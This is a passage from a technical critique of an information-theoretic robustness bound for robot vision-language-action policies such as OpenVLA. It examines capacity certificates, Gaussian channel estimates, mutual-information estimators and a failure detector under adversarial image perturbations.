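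The certificate is useful only for a randomised policy. If a deterministic policy acts differently on the clean image and on the image perturbed by some allowed δ, an attacker can pick between the two images at random and the action will reveal which one was picked, so C is at least ln 2. This holds whether the action changes by one bin or across the whole range. If the action never changes, C is zero, but proving that it never changes is the original problem. OpenVLA could be randomised by sampling from its token probabilities instead of taking the most probable token, but that alone would not be enough, because an attack can push a token's probability from near one to near zero.

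For a randomised policy, the certificate still needs an upper bound on C. Testing particular attacks gives only lower bounds, since a stronger attack may exist. To prove an upper bound, one can choose any convenient distribution Q and bound the divergence of every P_δ from it. Scarlett and Cevher explain that the largest of these divergences is an upper bound on the mutual information, however the input is chosen, and hence on the capacity. Adding Gaussian noise to the image makes such a proof possible for large networks.

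### Where the capacity bound is loose

The simple limit is less accurate when the policy is nearly certain of its action. If the attacker can only lower the probability of closing the gripper from 0.99 to 0.95, the true difference is 0.04. The capacity is about 0.0076 nats, so the limit is 0.12, three times the true difference.

The limit on total variation can be much looser when there are many possible actions. Suppose a policy ignores the image and makes a fixed move 99% of the time, and lets the perturbation select any of OpenVLA's 256⁷ token combinations the other 1%. The action distributions differ by only 0.01 in total variation, but in the rare cases the action carries a great deal of information about δ. Cuff and Yu work through a channel of this kind, and their formula gives a capacity of 0.01 × 38.8, or 0.39 nats, which limits total variation only to 0.88.

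One remedy is to look at a single event, such as whether the robot makes one particular dangerous move. Merging all other actions into one outcome cannot add information, so the capacity cannot rise. Here it drops to 0.0037 nats, and the limit drops to 0.09. That limit is still nine times the true difference, so bounding the total variation distance directly is better where a proof can do so.

### Average-case and worst-case guarantees

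The maximum in the definition of C is essential. Suppose that, at a fixed image, a policy opens the gripper only when δ is one particular pattern, and that random perturbations produce that pattern one time in a million. The mutual information between random perturbations and the action is about 0.000015 nats. Using this value for C in the formula would suggest that no perturbation can shift any probability by more than 0.005. But an attacker who knows the pattern can open the gripper every time, and the true capacity is 0.69 nats.

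*Differential Privacy versus Quantitative Information Flow* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2010) gives a privacy example with the same flaw: the mutual information shrinks to zero as one input becomes rarer, no matter how distinctive the output for that input is. Cuff and Yu point out more generally that mutual information needs a probability distribution over the inputs, whereas a guarantee should depend only on the mechanism. Maximising the mutual information over all input distributions removes the need to assume one.

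Holding the image fixed matters just as much. The policy in the earlier example reverses its move when the corner pixel is lit. If the attacker lights that pixel at random half the time, left and right are equally common across all scenes whether or not it is lit, so the action is independent of δ and I(δ; Ã) is zero. For any single image, though, lighting the pixel always reverses the move, and the capacity is 0.69 nats. Cuff and Yu handle the corresponding problem in a database by conditioning on all the other entries.

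Tai's I(A; Ã) averages over scenes and over the perturbations the attack produced, so even a version that measured stability properly would describe only typical behaviour under that attack. The capacity certificate covers every allowed perturbation, but for one image at a time. If engineers certify 95% of a set of test images, that figure is again an average over scenes. It doesn't cover a new image the robot sees unless someone computes a certificate for that image too.

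### Certifying a whole episode

Cuff and Yu show that when a mechanism gives a sequence of randomised answers, the limits on the information in each answer add up to a limit for the whole sequence. The same reasoning applies to a robot if the policy draws fresh randomness at every step and the capacity is at most C at every image the robot could reach. After T steps, the KL divergence between an attacked episode and one in which each action comes from the central distribution Q is then at most TC. Any two attacks, including ones that adapt to earlier steps, therefore produce episodes within √(2TC) of each other in total variation.

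If each step has a capacity of 0.00005 nats, each decision can shift by at most 0.01. Adding these shifts directly gave a useless limit for a 220-step episode. Adding the capacities instead gives √(2 × 220 × 0.00005), or about 0.15, so the attack can raise the probability of failure by at most about 15 percentage points. To keep the increase below 10 percentage points, each decision could shift by at most about 0.0067. That is about fifteen times the shift that direct addition allows, but the policy's choices must still hardly respond to the attacker at any single step.

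## Where the bound is applied: pixels, encoder features and action tokens

An attack affects the budget in Tai's theorem only through the channel term, I(X; X̃). Computing that term exactly would require the probability of every possible camera image, so Tai uses a formula for Gaussian noise, applied first to pixels and then to features inside OpenVLA. For attacks of the same size on the same tasks, the results range from 61 to about 118,600 nats. None of them is a proven upper bound on the channel term. The seven action tokens at the end of the network give a smaller upper bound that is easy to prove.

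### The Gaussian channel formula

Suppose a pixel's brightness varies from scene to scene with variance λ, and the perturbation adds independent noise with variance σ². If both are Gaussian, the original and the noisy brightness share

½ ln(1 + λ/σ²) nats.

The formula is the entropy of the noisy brightness minus the entropy that remains when the original brightness is known. A Gaussian variable with variance v has a differential entropy of ½ ln(2πev). The noisy brightness has variance λ + σ². When the original is known, only the noise is uncertain, and its variance is σ². The formula gives 0.35 nats when signal and noise have equal variance, and 2.30 nats when the signal variance is 99 times the noise variance.

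Neighbouring pixels vary together, so adding up this formula pixel by pixel would count the same information repeatedly. Principal component analysis (PCA) avoids this by rewriting the image as a set of uncorrelated patterns, or eigenmodes, such as overall brightness or the contrast between the left and right halves. Each mode i has its own variance λᵢ. If the noise has variance σ² in every direction, the formula becomes

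I(X; X̃) = Σ ½ ln(1 + λᵢ/σ²).

If two modes have variances of 1 and 0.01 and the noise in each has variance 0.1, the strong mode contributes ½ ln 11, or 1.20 nats, and the weak one ½ ln 1.1, or 0.05 nats, for a total of 1.25. Splitting the same total variance evenly, at 0.505 each, would give 1.80 nats. The logarithm flattens as variance grows, so an even split always gives the largest total.

Real images are not Gaussian, but the formula is still an upper bound for images of any distribution if the noise is Gaussian and independent of the signal. *A Distributionally Robust Approach to Shannon Limits using the Wasserstein Distance* (Malik, Kargin and colleagues, 2024) proves that, under these conditions, no signal has more mutual information with its noisy version than a Gaussian signal with the same covariance.

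### Tai's values and the encoder corollary

The LIBERO frames that Tai uses have 128 × 128 pixels in three colours, or 49,152 colour values. The figures for ε = 8/255 are:

| Where in the network | How Tai obtains the figure | Nats |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | Gaussian formula, variance spread evenly | about 118,600 |
| Pixels | Gaussian formula, PCA on 1,500 frames per suite | about 3,900 |
| Encoder features | Gaussian formula, PCA on 200 samples per suite | 61 (Object), 80 (Goal), 87 (Spatial), 116 (Long) |
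| Encoder features | Contrastive lower bound, Spatial suite | at least 4.6 |
| Action tokens | Seven tokens with 256 possible values each | at most 38.8 |

The contrastive figure comes from a test of how well the features of each clean image identify their perturbed partner in a batch of 128. Perfect matching would give ln 128, or 4.85 nats, so 4.6 is close to the method's maximum and the true value may be much higher.

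The encoder rows rest on a corollary of the theorem. If a policy computes its actions only from features φ(X), the data processing inequality can start from the features:

I(A; Ã) ≤ I(φ(X); φ(X̃)) ≤ I(X; X̃).

The mutual information between the clean and perturbed features can therefore replace the channel term in the budget. For example, if an encoder outputs only whether a cup is on the left or the right, its clean and perturbed features share at most 0.69 nats, however many pixels the camera has. The robustness term of any policy built on that encoder is then also at most 0.69 nats.

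The tighter limit covers only policies that use the same encoder, whatever their action head, and a robot with a different encoder could exceed it. Tai describes OpenVLA's encoder as frozen, but *OpenVLA* reports that fine-tuning the encoder during training was crucial for good performance. The corollary still holds, because it only requires the encoder to stay fixed during the test. However, a value computed for the original DINOv2 and SigLIP networks would not apply to OpenVLA.

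The value also depends on the attack and on any defence, because σ² in feature space measures how far the perturbation moves the features. In Tai's tests on the Spatial suite, JPEG-compressing the perturbed image cuts this variance from 0.556 to 0.161, which raises the computed value from 87 to 156 nats.

The corollary also needs a small correction for the instruction, which the language model reads but the encoder does not. The attacker does not change the instruction, so the clean and attacked actions can share information through it. With ten tasks per suite, the instruction has an entropy of at most 2.3 nats. Even if the attack also depends on the instruction, the correction is at most twice that, or 4.6 nats.

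### Noise that depends on the image

The Gaussian formula is an upper bound only if the noise is Gaussian and independent of the image. PGD noise is neither, and even independent noise can violate the bound if it isn't Gaussian. Suppose a pixel's brightness, measured from its average, is +1.05ε or −1.05ε with equal probability, and an attacker who cannot see it adds +ε or −ε at random. The four possible sums, ±2.05ε and ±0.05ε, are all different, so the original brightness can be recovered exactly from the perturbed one. Their mutual information is therefore ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The signal has variance 1.1025ε² and the noise ε², so the formula gives 0.37 nats, about half the true value.

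An underestimate of this kind is expected. Gaussian noise minimises the capacity of an additive-noise channel for a given noise variance, a classical result described in *Worst-Case Additive Noise in Wireless Networks* (Shomorony and Avestimehr, 2012). The Gaussian formula is therefore a lower limit on capacity for noise of any other shape with the same variance.

An attack that depends on the image can increase the error. Suppose brightness is equally likely to take any of the 240 levels from 8 to 247. The attacker lowers every level below 128 by 8 and raises every other level by 8, staying within a budget of 8/255. No two levels end up the same, so the mutual information between the original and perturbed brightness is ln 240, or 5.48 nats. The brightness has variance 4,800 and the change has variance 64, so the formula gives 2.17 nats.

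PGD that starts from the clean image is also deterministic, so the clean observation determines the perturbed one. The channel term then equals the entropy of the perturbed observation. If brightness were continuous, this term would usually be infinite, because a continuous variable has infinite mutual information with a continuous function of itself, as *Minimal Achievable Sufficient Statistic Learning* (2019) proves.

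Tai argues that the formula is still valid for adaptive attacks because the theorem needs only some upper bound, and the PCA sum bounds the capacity of the whole set of allowed perturbations instead of the information under one attack. The theorem does work with any valid upper bound, but the capacity of a set of perturbations can mean two things, and the PCA sum is not a valid upper bound under either.

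- It could mean the most information that any allowed perturbation lets through. The allowed set includes leaving the image unchanged, so this maximum is the full entropy of the image, which the PCA sum does not bound.
- It could mean the compound capacity that Malik and colleagues study, the rate that a sender can achieve whichever noise in the set occurs. This capacity falls as the set grows, because the sender must allow for worse noise. A particular attack can let more information through, so this quantity cannot limit the channel term from above.

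The entropy of the clean image, by contrast, is a valid upper bound on the image's share of the channel term for every attack. For a LIBERO frame with 8 bits per colour value, this entropy is at most 49,152 × ln 256, or about 272,600 nats. The true entropy may be far lower, because a simulator renders each frame from the positions of the robot and the objects. If 30 numbers with 1,000 possible values each fully determined the frame, its entropy would be at most about 207 nats. Tai's figure of 3,900 may therefore be above the true channel term, although the Gaussian formula does not prove it.

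The formula would become valid if the robot's own software added Gaussian noise to every image after the attack. This noise would be independent of the attack, and the argument of Malik and colleagues would apply, with the covariance of the attacked images replacing that of the clean ones.

The same problems arise in feature space, where the encoder turns a pixel change into a feature change that depends on the image. Tai also uses a single noise variance for all features. Suppose two feature modes each have signal variance 1, with noise variances of 0.19 and 0.01. Even if the noise were Gaussian and independent, the modes would together carry 3.22 nats, while using the average noise variance of 0.1 for both gives 2.40 nats.

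### Modes that the samples do not reveal

PCA on n samples can find at most n − 1 modes. Tai's 1,500 frames per suite can therefore give at most 1,499 of the 49,152 pixel modes, and 200 samples can give at most 199 of the 2,176 feature modes. All the other modes enter the sum with zero variance.

For an artificial image of 1,000 independent pixels, each with variance 1, and noise with variance 1, the correct sum is 1,000 × ½ ln 2, or 347 nats. PCA on 11 sample images finds only ten modes and attributes all the variation to them, so each has a variance of about 100 and the sum is 10 × ½ ln 101, or about 23 nats. For independent samples, the computed sum is too low on average and rises on average with every extra image, by Jensen's inequality, because the sum is a concave function of the covariance matrix.

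Tai's pixel figures depend strongly on the number of frames. Doubling ε quadruples the noise variance, which lowers the contribution of each mode far above the noise by ln 2, or 0.69 nats. If all 1,499 modes were that strong, the total would fall by 1,039 nats. The reported value falls by 1,038 between 2/255 and 4/255, from 5,970 to 4,932. Nearly every mode that the frames could reveal is therefore far above the noise, and the number of frames limits the sum. Tai also reports that PCA lowers the evenly spread figure by a factor of about 30, which is close to the sample's ratio of 33 colour values per mode.

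If each of the 47,653 missing pixel modes had a variance one-tenth that of the noise, together they would add about 2,270 nats of information while accounting for less than a thousandth of the image's total variance.

The different sample sizes also exaggerate the gain from moving to the encoder. At 8/255, Tai's encoder values are 37 to 60 times lower than the pixel values. But with only 200 frames, the pixel formula would have given at most about 1,030 nats instead of 3,900. So nearly a factor of four in the reported gain comes from using fewer samples.

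The feature values are uncertain for the same reason. For the Spatial suite, Tai reports a total feature variance of about 685 and a noise variance of 0.556. If the feature variance were spread evenly over all 2,176 features, the formula would give its largest possible sum, about 490 nats. The reported value is 87 nats, and the correct sum over all modes could be well above that.

*Law of Log Determinant of Sample Covariance Matrix* (2013) shows that no method can consistently estimate the log-determinant of a covariance matrix, which is the sum of the logarithms of the mode variances, when there are more dimensions than samples. Assuming more structure, such as that most entries of the matrix are zero, does not help. The result does not carry over directly to Tai's sum, because the 1 inside each logarithm stops very weak modes from dominating.

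Another problem with Tai's pixel figure is that the attack changes the enlarged 224 × 224 image that OpenVLA receives, not the recorded 128 × 128 frame. Enlarging spreads each pattern over about three times as many pixels, so independent pixel noise averages out better. This would add at most 0.56 nats per mode, or about 840 nats over the 1,499 modes.

### Pooled features and image patches

Tai pools the encoder's output into one vector of 2,176 numbers per image. *OpenVLA* instead describes passing the features of all 256 image patches to the language model as separate tokens. At 2,176 numbers per patch, the encoder passes on about 557,000 numbers per image.

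The pooled vector is computed only from the patch features, so by the data processing inequality it contains no more information about the image than they do. A limit on the information in the pooled vector therefore does not limit the information available to a policy that reads the patch features. Suppose an image has two patches, one of which contains a cup, and each patch has one feature, equal to 1 if the cup is there and 0 if not. The average is ½ wherever the cup is, so the pooled feature contains no information about its position, and the corollary applied to it would limit the robustness term to zero. But a policy that reads the patches can move towards the cup both with and without a harmless perturbation, which gives it a robustness term of 0.69 nats.

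Real encoders mix information between patches, so OpenVLA's pooled vector probably retains some information about position, which is important for a robot, but how much is unknown. *OpenVLA* suggests that fine-tuning the encoder helped because the pretrained networks may miss fine spatial details. The contrastive lower bound still holds after pooling. If the pooled clean and perturbed features share at least 4.6 nats of information, so do the patch features and the pixels.

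### A feature-space ceiling for classifiers

Some years before Tai's preprint, Zhu, Zhang and Evans (2020), in *Learning Adversarially Robust Representations via Worst-Case Mutual Information Maximization*, derived a ceiling for any classifier that sees an image only through its features g(X). They define "representation vulnerability" as the largest drop in mutual information between an image and its features that an attacker can cause by moving each image by at most ε. Subtracting this drop from the clean value, I(X; g(X)), leaves the worst-case information, I_w. If K classes are equally common, every classifier built on these features has an error rate under attack of at least

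1 − (I_w + ln 2)/ln K.

This is a form of Fano's inequality. Unlike Tai's corollary, it limits the error rate itself and covers the worst attack within the budget.

Zhu and colleagues computed the ceiling on accuracy under attack from the outputs of several networks classifying CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. For one network trained on attacked images, the estimated worst-case information was 1.08 nats, which gave a ceiling of (1.08 + 0.69)/2.30, or 77%. Networks trained this way typically had ceilings of about 75% and measured accuracies of about 50%. For ordinary networks, both the estimated information and the accuracy under attack were close to zero, but the ceiling was still about 30% because the formula adds ln 2 (0.69) to the information.

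These percentages are estimates, not proven ceilings, because the mutual information estimator tends to give values that are too low, which makes the ceilings too low. Even on clean images, the reported information between an image and its features is at most 1.75 nats. *Minimal Achievable Sufficient Statistic Learning* shows that the true value would be infinite for these deterministic networks if the images were continuous. The theorem can still give a useful ceiling, because an attacker may be able to move many images to the same features, which makes the worst-case information small. But the 77% figure depends on how closely the estimate matches that worst case.

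Zhu and colleagues also found that the encoder affects how accurate a classifier can be under attack. They trained one encoder to keep as much information as possible about clean images and another to keep as much as possible under attack, then trained a small classifier on each encoder's output for attacked images. Accuracy under attack was 15.1% with the first encoder and 31.5% with the second, compared with 40.5% for a network trained end to end on attacked images.

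### The limit set by the action tokens

Mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of either variable, and the entropy of OpenVLA's seven action tokens is at most 38.8 nats, so

I(A; Ã) ≤ H(A) ≤ 38.8 nats.

The action limit of 38.8 nats is below every encoder value that Tai reports, the lowest of which is 38.9 nats for the Object suite at 16/255. For the Spatial suite at 8/255, Tai estimates the expert's entropy at 26.8 nats. Adding the encoder value to this gives a budget of 113.9 nats for capability plus robustness, while adding the action limit gives 65.6. If the expert's actions use the same format, their entropy is also at most 38.8 nats, so capability plus robustness cannot exceed 77.6 nats for OpenVLA on any task.

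The action limit does not require a covariance matrix, Gaussian noise or any assumption about the encoder. It also holds where Tai's theorem can fail, such as when a policy reuses a random seed or reads joint angles that the attacker does not change. Tai uses the inequality I(A; Ã) ≤ H(A) only as a separate check on estimates for three models, not to tighten the budget.

The action limit does not depend on the attack, so the bound on robustness falls with larger perturbations only if the channel term drops below the entropy of the policy's actions. Small pixel changes may never reduce the channel term that far, but blacking out the image would.

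The limit also depends on the action format. π0-FAST, a version of π0 that outputs tokens, uses a vocabulary of 2,048 and a variable number of tokens for each group of actions, according to *SCALE* (2026). Each token can carry up to 7.6 nats, so six tokens have a higher limit than OpenVLA's seven, though the six may cover several time steps.

*The Compression Gap* (2026) suggests that the action format can also limit a policy's performance. It applied the same vision-encoder upgrades to a policy with discrete action tokens and one with continuous actions, and tested both on LIBERO. How much the upgrades helped depended on the action format. The paper attributes this to the token codebook, whose fixed capacity limits the information that can reach the action however good the encoder is. The experiments measured task success, not resistance to attack, and the codebook differs from OpenVLA's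 equal-width bins.

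## Estimating the realised information from samples

The 38.8-nat limit on OpenVLA's action tokens comes from counting. Finding how much information a policy's actions actually share with the expert's, or with its own actions under attack, requires data. Tai ran OpenVLA on recorded LIBERO frames and estimated both terms from the resulting pairs of actions. The capability estimates use 5,000 pairs per suite. The robustness estimates use 200 pairs for each combination of suite, attack budget and random seed. Three methods gave very different answers:

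| Estimator | Capability term | Robustness term |
|---|---|---|
| MINE (neural network) | 0.02 to 0.38 nats | −1.19 to −0.14 nats |
| KSG (nearest neighbours) | negative in all four suites | −0.87 and −0.82 nats, in one setting |
| Histogram with Miller–Madow correction | 2.68 to 9.04 nats | 0.88 to 1.53 nats |

Mutual information is never negative, and the estimated leakage is almost zero, so every negative entry is an estimation error.

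### MINE

Belghazi, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *Mutual Information Neural Estimation*, introduced MINE. It compares real pairs of actions with shuffled pairs, in which each action gets a partner from a different sample. For any function T that assigns a score to each pair,

I(A; Ã) ≥ (average of T over real pairs) − ln(average of e^T over shuffled pairs).

A neural network computes T, and training maximises the right-hand side. Suppose a policy moves left or right equally often and the attack never changes its move. Real pairs then always match, and shuffled pairs match half the time. Scoring a match as 1 and a mismatch as 0 gives 1 − ln(½e + ½), or 0.38 nats. Scoring a match as 3 gives 0.64, and higher scores bring the estimate closer to the true value of 0.69.

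The inequality holds for exact averages, but a finite sample gives only approximate ones. A few rare pairs can dominate the second average because e^T grows so fast. Belghazi and colleagues found that small training batches bias the network's updates, and they reduced this bias with a running average. In their tests on Gaussian data, MINE was almost exact for two one-dimensional variables and more accurate than KSG at 20 dimensions. *Rethinking Latent Redundancy in Behavior Cloning* (2025) uses MINE for robot policies that learn by copying demonstrations.

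Tai tested MINE on simulated seven-dimensional data with known mutual information. Its median error was 49% with 500 samples and 16% with 20,000. The mean error stayed near 60% because some training runs failed badly. On three kinds of non-Gaussian data, the median error ranged from 21% to 52%. Tai concluded that MINE needs at least 5,000 samples, but the robustness estimates use 200.

Tai also ran the policy trained for the Spatial suite on the Long suite, and MINE estimated its capability at −0.13 nats. The true value cannot be negative, so this estimate is wrong by at least 0.13 nats, which is as large as the estimate for the policy trained on the Long suite itself. A network that gave every pair the same score would have produced an estimate of zero, which is closer to the true value.

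The capability estimates from MINE are also implausibly low. The highest is 0.38 nats, about as much information as the 90% sensor gives about a single choice between left and right. OpenVLA completes most LIBERO tasks, which would be hard if its seven-number actions contained so little information about the expert's.

### Contrastive and nearest-neighbour estimates

InfoNCE, the contrastive method that Tai applied to the encoder features, trains a network to pick out the true partner of each item in a batch of K pairs. The estimate is ln K minus the average loss on this task. The loss is never negative, so the estimate cannot exceed ln K, however much information the pairs share. To reach 38.8 nats, a batch would need 256⁷ pairs, or about 7 × 10¹⁶.

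KSG, named after Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger, uses distances instead of a neural network. For each sample, it finds the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour, comparing the clean and attacked actions together. It then counts how many samples lie within that distance when it compares only the clean actions (n₁), and again for the attacked actions (n₂). With N samples, the estimate is roughly the average of

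ln[kN/(n₁n₂)].

If the two actions are independent, about n₁n₂/N samples fall within both distances by chance. This number is close to k, so the estimate is close to zero. With 200 samples and k = 5, n₁ = n₂ = 32 gives −0.02 nats, while n₁ = n₂ = 10 gives 2.3 nats. The method assumes that the data are spread smoothly around each sample, which becomes less realistic as dimensions increase. It is also designed for continuous data, but OpenVLA's actions come from a fixed list of values, so different samples can coincide exactly.

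### Why the histogram finds information in unrelated actions

The histogram estimator divides each action coordinate into bins, counts the pairs in each cell of the grid, and treats the observed frequencies as exact probabilities. Tai uses 256 bins for capability and 16 for robustness, and adds separate estimates for the seven coordinates.

Even when two actions are unrelated, some cells receive more pairs than others by chance, and the estimator mistakes this unevenness for dependence. For independent variables with K bins each and N samples, the usual approximation to the resulting bias is

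(K − 1)²/(2N).

With 16 bins and 200 samples, the bias is 225/400, or about 0.56 nats per coordinate. Over seven coordinates, the estimator would give about 3.9 nats of shared information where none exists.

The Miller–Madow correction reduces this bias by adding (m − 1)/(2N) to each estimated entropy, where m is usually the number of occupied bins. It works well when the samples fill the grid, but here there are only 200 samples for 256 cells. If the two actions were independent and spread evenly over the bins, the true information would be zero, but the uncorrected estimate would average about 0.64 nats (the approximation above is poor for so few samples). Only about 139 cells would be occupied, so the correction would remove about 0.27 nats. The remaining 0.37 nats per coordinate would add up to 2.6 nats over seven coordinates, more than any of the robustness values Tai reports for OpenVLA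 under PGD.

Real actions are less evenly spread, so the remaining bias is probably smaller. The histogram estimates for the version of OpenVLA trained on attacked images are 0.08 to 0.21 nats, so the remaining bias for that policy must be far below 2.6 nats. But the bias depends on how widely a policy's actions are spread, which makes comparisons between policies unreliable. OpenVLA-OFT and SmolVLA, a smaller policy with 500 million parameters, have higher robustness estimates than OpenVLA, at 1.62 to 2.87 nats. Their actions are also more spread out, so some of the difference may be bias.

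The remaining bias could be measured directly by pairing each clean action with an attacked action from a different image. This shuffling removes any real dependence but keeps the spread of both actions, so any information still estimated is bias. Tai reports no such baseline, although it would need no further runs of the policy.

The capability estimates have the same problem. With 256 bins, 5,000 samples have to cover 65,536 cells per coordinate. Even after correction, evenly spread, independent actions would give an estimate of about 2.1 nats per coordinate, or 15 in total, which is more than Tai's highest estimate of 9.04. The expert's actions are more concentrated, but the remaining bias is again unknown.

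Tai also replaces negative terms with zero, which adds a small upward bias if it does this for each coordinate. In the 16-bin example, a perfectly corrected estimate would vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.05 nats. Setting the negative values to zero would raise its average by 0.02 nats per coordinate, or 0.15 nats in total.

Adding up the mutual information of each coordinate can count the same information more than once. Suppose a hand moves either forward and down or backward and up, equally often, and the attack changes nothing. The forward and vertical coordinates each share 0.69 nats with their attacked versions, for a total of 1.39 nats. But the whole action is a single choice between two options, so it shares only 0.69 nats with its attacked version. Tai treats the histogram value as a lower bound because binning cannot add information. That reasoning holds for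 the exact mutual information between the binned actions, but not for a sum over dependent coordinates or an estimate with an upward bias.

### A capability value that never changes

Tai also reports a "self-consistency" capability, which is the entropy of a policy's binned actions on 200 clean images and does not involve the expert. For OpenVLA, it is 7.54 nats in every combination of suite, attack budget and seed. The attack budget should make no difference because the images are clean, but the suite could, because the four suites use differently fine-tuned versions of OpenVLA and different scenes.

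Tai attributes the constant value to OpenVLA's nearly deterministic output, but that doesn't explain why four versions of the policy, on four sets of images, have the same entropy to two decimal places. The value also equals the Spatial suite's capability measured against the expert on 5,000 pairs, which Tai describes as a different quantity. Reusing the Spatial value throughout the table would explain both coincidences, but Tai doesn't say this happened.

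### Whether the true robustness term is near zero

For the Spatial suite at 8/255, Tai repeated the robustness estimate with more samples. MINE gave −0.34 nats with 200 samples, −0.08 with 1,000 and −0.13 with 2,000. KSG gave −0.87 or −0.82 with 2,000 samples, depending on the number of neighbours. Tai concludes that the true value is near zero, because the attack either fails to change a token or moves it to a nearly random bin. Yet Tai's main robustness figure for this setting is the histogram's 1.37 nats. Most of that figure is bias if the true value is near zero, whereas MINE and KSG both miss most of the dependence if the true value is close to 1.37.

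The negative estimates are weak evidence for a value near zero. KSG also gave a negative estimate for capability, with 5,000 samples, where the true value is very probably well above zero. The histogram estimates hardly change with the size of the attack. Averaged over the four suites, they are 1.24, 1.31, 1.29 and 1.30 nats as the budget grows from 2/255 to 16/255, which is the pattern a constant bias would produce.

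Another of Tai's tests suggests that the histogram estimate reflects some real dependence. Square Attack, which searches for harmful perturbations without using gradients, moved OpenVLA's actions by 0.40 to 0.58 on average at 8/255, less than PGD did at any budget (0.72 to 0.92). The histogram estimate was higher under Square Attack than under PGD in three of the four suites. A weaker attack should leave more shared information, which would explain the higher estimates, although a different spread of attacked actions could also change the bias.

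### A limit on every estimator

McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, prove that some of these difficulties affect every estimator. Suppose a method takes N samples and gives a lower bound on mutual information that is correct with probability at least 99%, whatever distribution the samples come from. Then, for any distribution and at least 50 samples, the bound it gives is at most

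2 ln N + 5

with probability at least 96%. For 200 samples this limit is 15.6 nats, and for 5,000 it is 22.0. Tai estimates the expert's entropy on the Spatial suite at 26.8 nats, so no such method could reliably show from 5,000 samples that a policy captured all of it. Certifying 38.8 nats would take about 22 million samples.

The proof uses the fact that a sample without repeats cannot reveal how many values are possible. If a source has four million equally likely values, 200 samples are all different 99.5% of the time, and if it has a trillion trillion, they almost always are. The first source has an entropy of 15.2 nats and the second about 55. A method that must be right about both cannot safely report more than 15.2 nats from such a sample. Since mutual information never exceeds entropy, the same limit applies to lower bounds on mutual information.

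McAllester and Stratos also found an error in the original argument that a modest number of samples guarantees an accurate MINE estimate. The argument underestimated the effect of rare pairs on the average of e^T. Suppose one shuffled pair in 200 has a score T of 20 and the others score zero. The true average of e^T is about 2.4 million, but 200 samples miss the rare pair 37% of the time and then give an average of 1. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) uses a related theorem to reach the same conclusion, that a reliable lower bound needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with the mutual information.

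The limit of 15.6 nats is far above any value in dispute, so it does not explain why MINE fails on OpenVLA's robustness term. It also allows accurate estimates that come without a guarantee. McAllester and Stratos propose one that estimates two entropies separately and subtracts them, and they report realistic results on real data. Their estimate can be too high or too low, so it is neither an upper nor a lower bound.

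Even a perfect lower bound on I(A; Ã) would not certify a policy, as the reversing policy showed. A certificate needs an upper limit that covers every allowed perturbation. Sampled attacks cannot supply one, so it has to come from something engineers know in advance, such as the exact distribution of the noise the robot's software adds to each image.

Samples can still help with quantities that have a fixed range, such as the probability that a randomised policy closes the gripper on one image. An engineer can run the policy on that image 1,000 times with fresh noise and count how often the gripper closes. For any policy, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that the observed share exceeds the true probability by more than 0.048 in at most 1% of such tests. A rare outcome can't change the estimate much, because each run counts only as 0 or 1.

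### Tri-Info

Estimates that are useless as absolute values can still help to predict failures. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Tri-Info*, built a detector that watches a robot during an episode and raises an alarm when it expects the task to fail. It follows three signals over the 30 most recent steps:

- the entropy of the policy's actions
- the mutual information between consecutive actions
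- the mutual information between an action and the change of state around it

Yang and colleagues examined 20 failures of each of three kinds. The entropy of the robot's actions collapsed when it froze and rose when it drifted erratically. The third signal fell in a "phantom grasp", where the robot moves as if it were holding an object it never picked up. The information shared by consecutive actions fell in all three kinds of failure. It falls even when a robot freezes and repeats nearly the same action, for the same reason that the constant policy has a robustness term of zero.

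The detector compresses the policy's internal vectors for states and actions to seven numbers each, then applies KSG and a related entropy estimator. Each window supplies only 29 samples in up to 21 dimensions, and the samples come from consecutive and therefore similar moments. Yang and colleagues say that the resulting values in nats are not meaningful. They rescale each of the three signals and train a small recurrent network for each on how it changes over successful and failed episodes. The detector averages the three networks' failure probabilities and raises an alarm when the average exceeds a threshold set from successful episodes.

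The measure of success is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures that a detector catches and the share of successes that it does not flag. On the kinds of episodes it was trained on, Tri-Info averages 0.83, compared with 0.82 for SAFE, a detector that classifies the policy's internal vectors directly. SAFE is better at ranking failed episodes above successful ones, with an average score of 0.91 against 0.82 for Tri-Info. A much simpler signal, the average distance between neighbouring actions in the compressed space, reaches a balanced accuracy of 0.87.

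Tri-Info does better when the policy or robot changes. After training on π0 in LIBERO, it reaches 0.90 on π0.5, while SAFE drops to chance, 0.50. After training on π0.5 in simulation, it reaches 0.70 on a physical robot picking up blocks with π0.5, and 0.82 on one placing cups with a different policy, ACT. The physical tests have only 60 and 120 episodes. Averaged over the three transfers, Tri-Info reaches 0.81 and the best simple action statistic reaches 0.71.

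The threshold determines how early the alarm comes and how often it is false. In one test, a strict threshold caught 96% of failures and raised false alarms in 9% of successful episodes, with the first alarm coming on average 16% of the way through the episode. With a looser threshold, the first alarm came 5.5% of the way through, but the false alarm rate rose to 42%.

The detector can tolerate estimation errors that would invalidate a test of Tai's inequality, because the networks learn what the signals look like before a failure and do not need accurate values. It gives no guarantee, however. Yang and colleagues set the threshold on successful episodes also used for training, so they do not guarantee a particular false-alarm rate. They also tested the detector on ordinary failures, not attacks, and an attacker who knew the detector could search for perturbations that make the task fail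 while all three signals stay normal.

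## The gap between the bound and measured robustness

Slack is the part of the budget that the measured capability and robustness terms leave unused. Tai wants papers on defences to report it, for example by stating that a defence closed 60% of the slack at 4/255, instead of giving a robustness score that means little in another setting. This works only if slack depends mainly on the policy, but in Tai's measurements on OpenVLA it depends almost entirely on the channel term.

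### Simulated policies

Tai's first test uses simulated policies for which every quantity in the bound has an exact formula. The observation is a list of 4, 7 or 16 Gaussian numbers. The expert and the policy each multiply it by a matrix and add noise. The perturbation is Gaussian noise of standard deviation ε. Varying the sizes, noise levels, perturbation strengths and random seeds gives 252 cells. The slack was not negative in any of them, whether Tai used the exact formulas or estimated the terms with MINE.

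The exact formulas had to give this result. The theorem does not cover continuous actions without rounding, but Tai added random noise to the expert's actions. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.3 and an entropy of 0.21 nats per action coordinate. Because this entropy is positive, even a perfect policy leaves some uncertainty about the expert's action, and capability stays below the expert's entropy. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the noise would have an entropy of −0.88 nats per coordinate, and a precise enough policy could violate the continuous formula.

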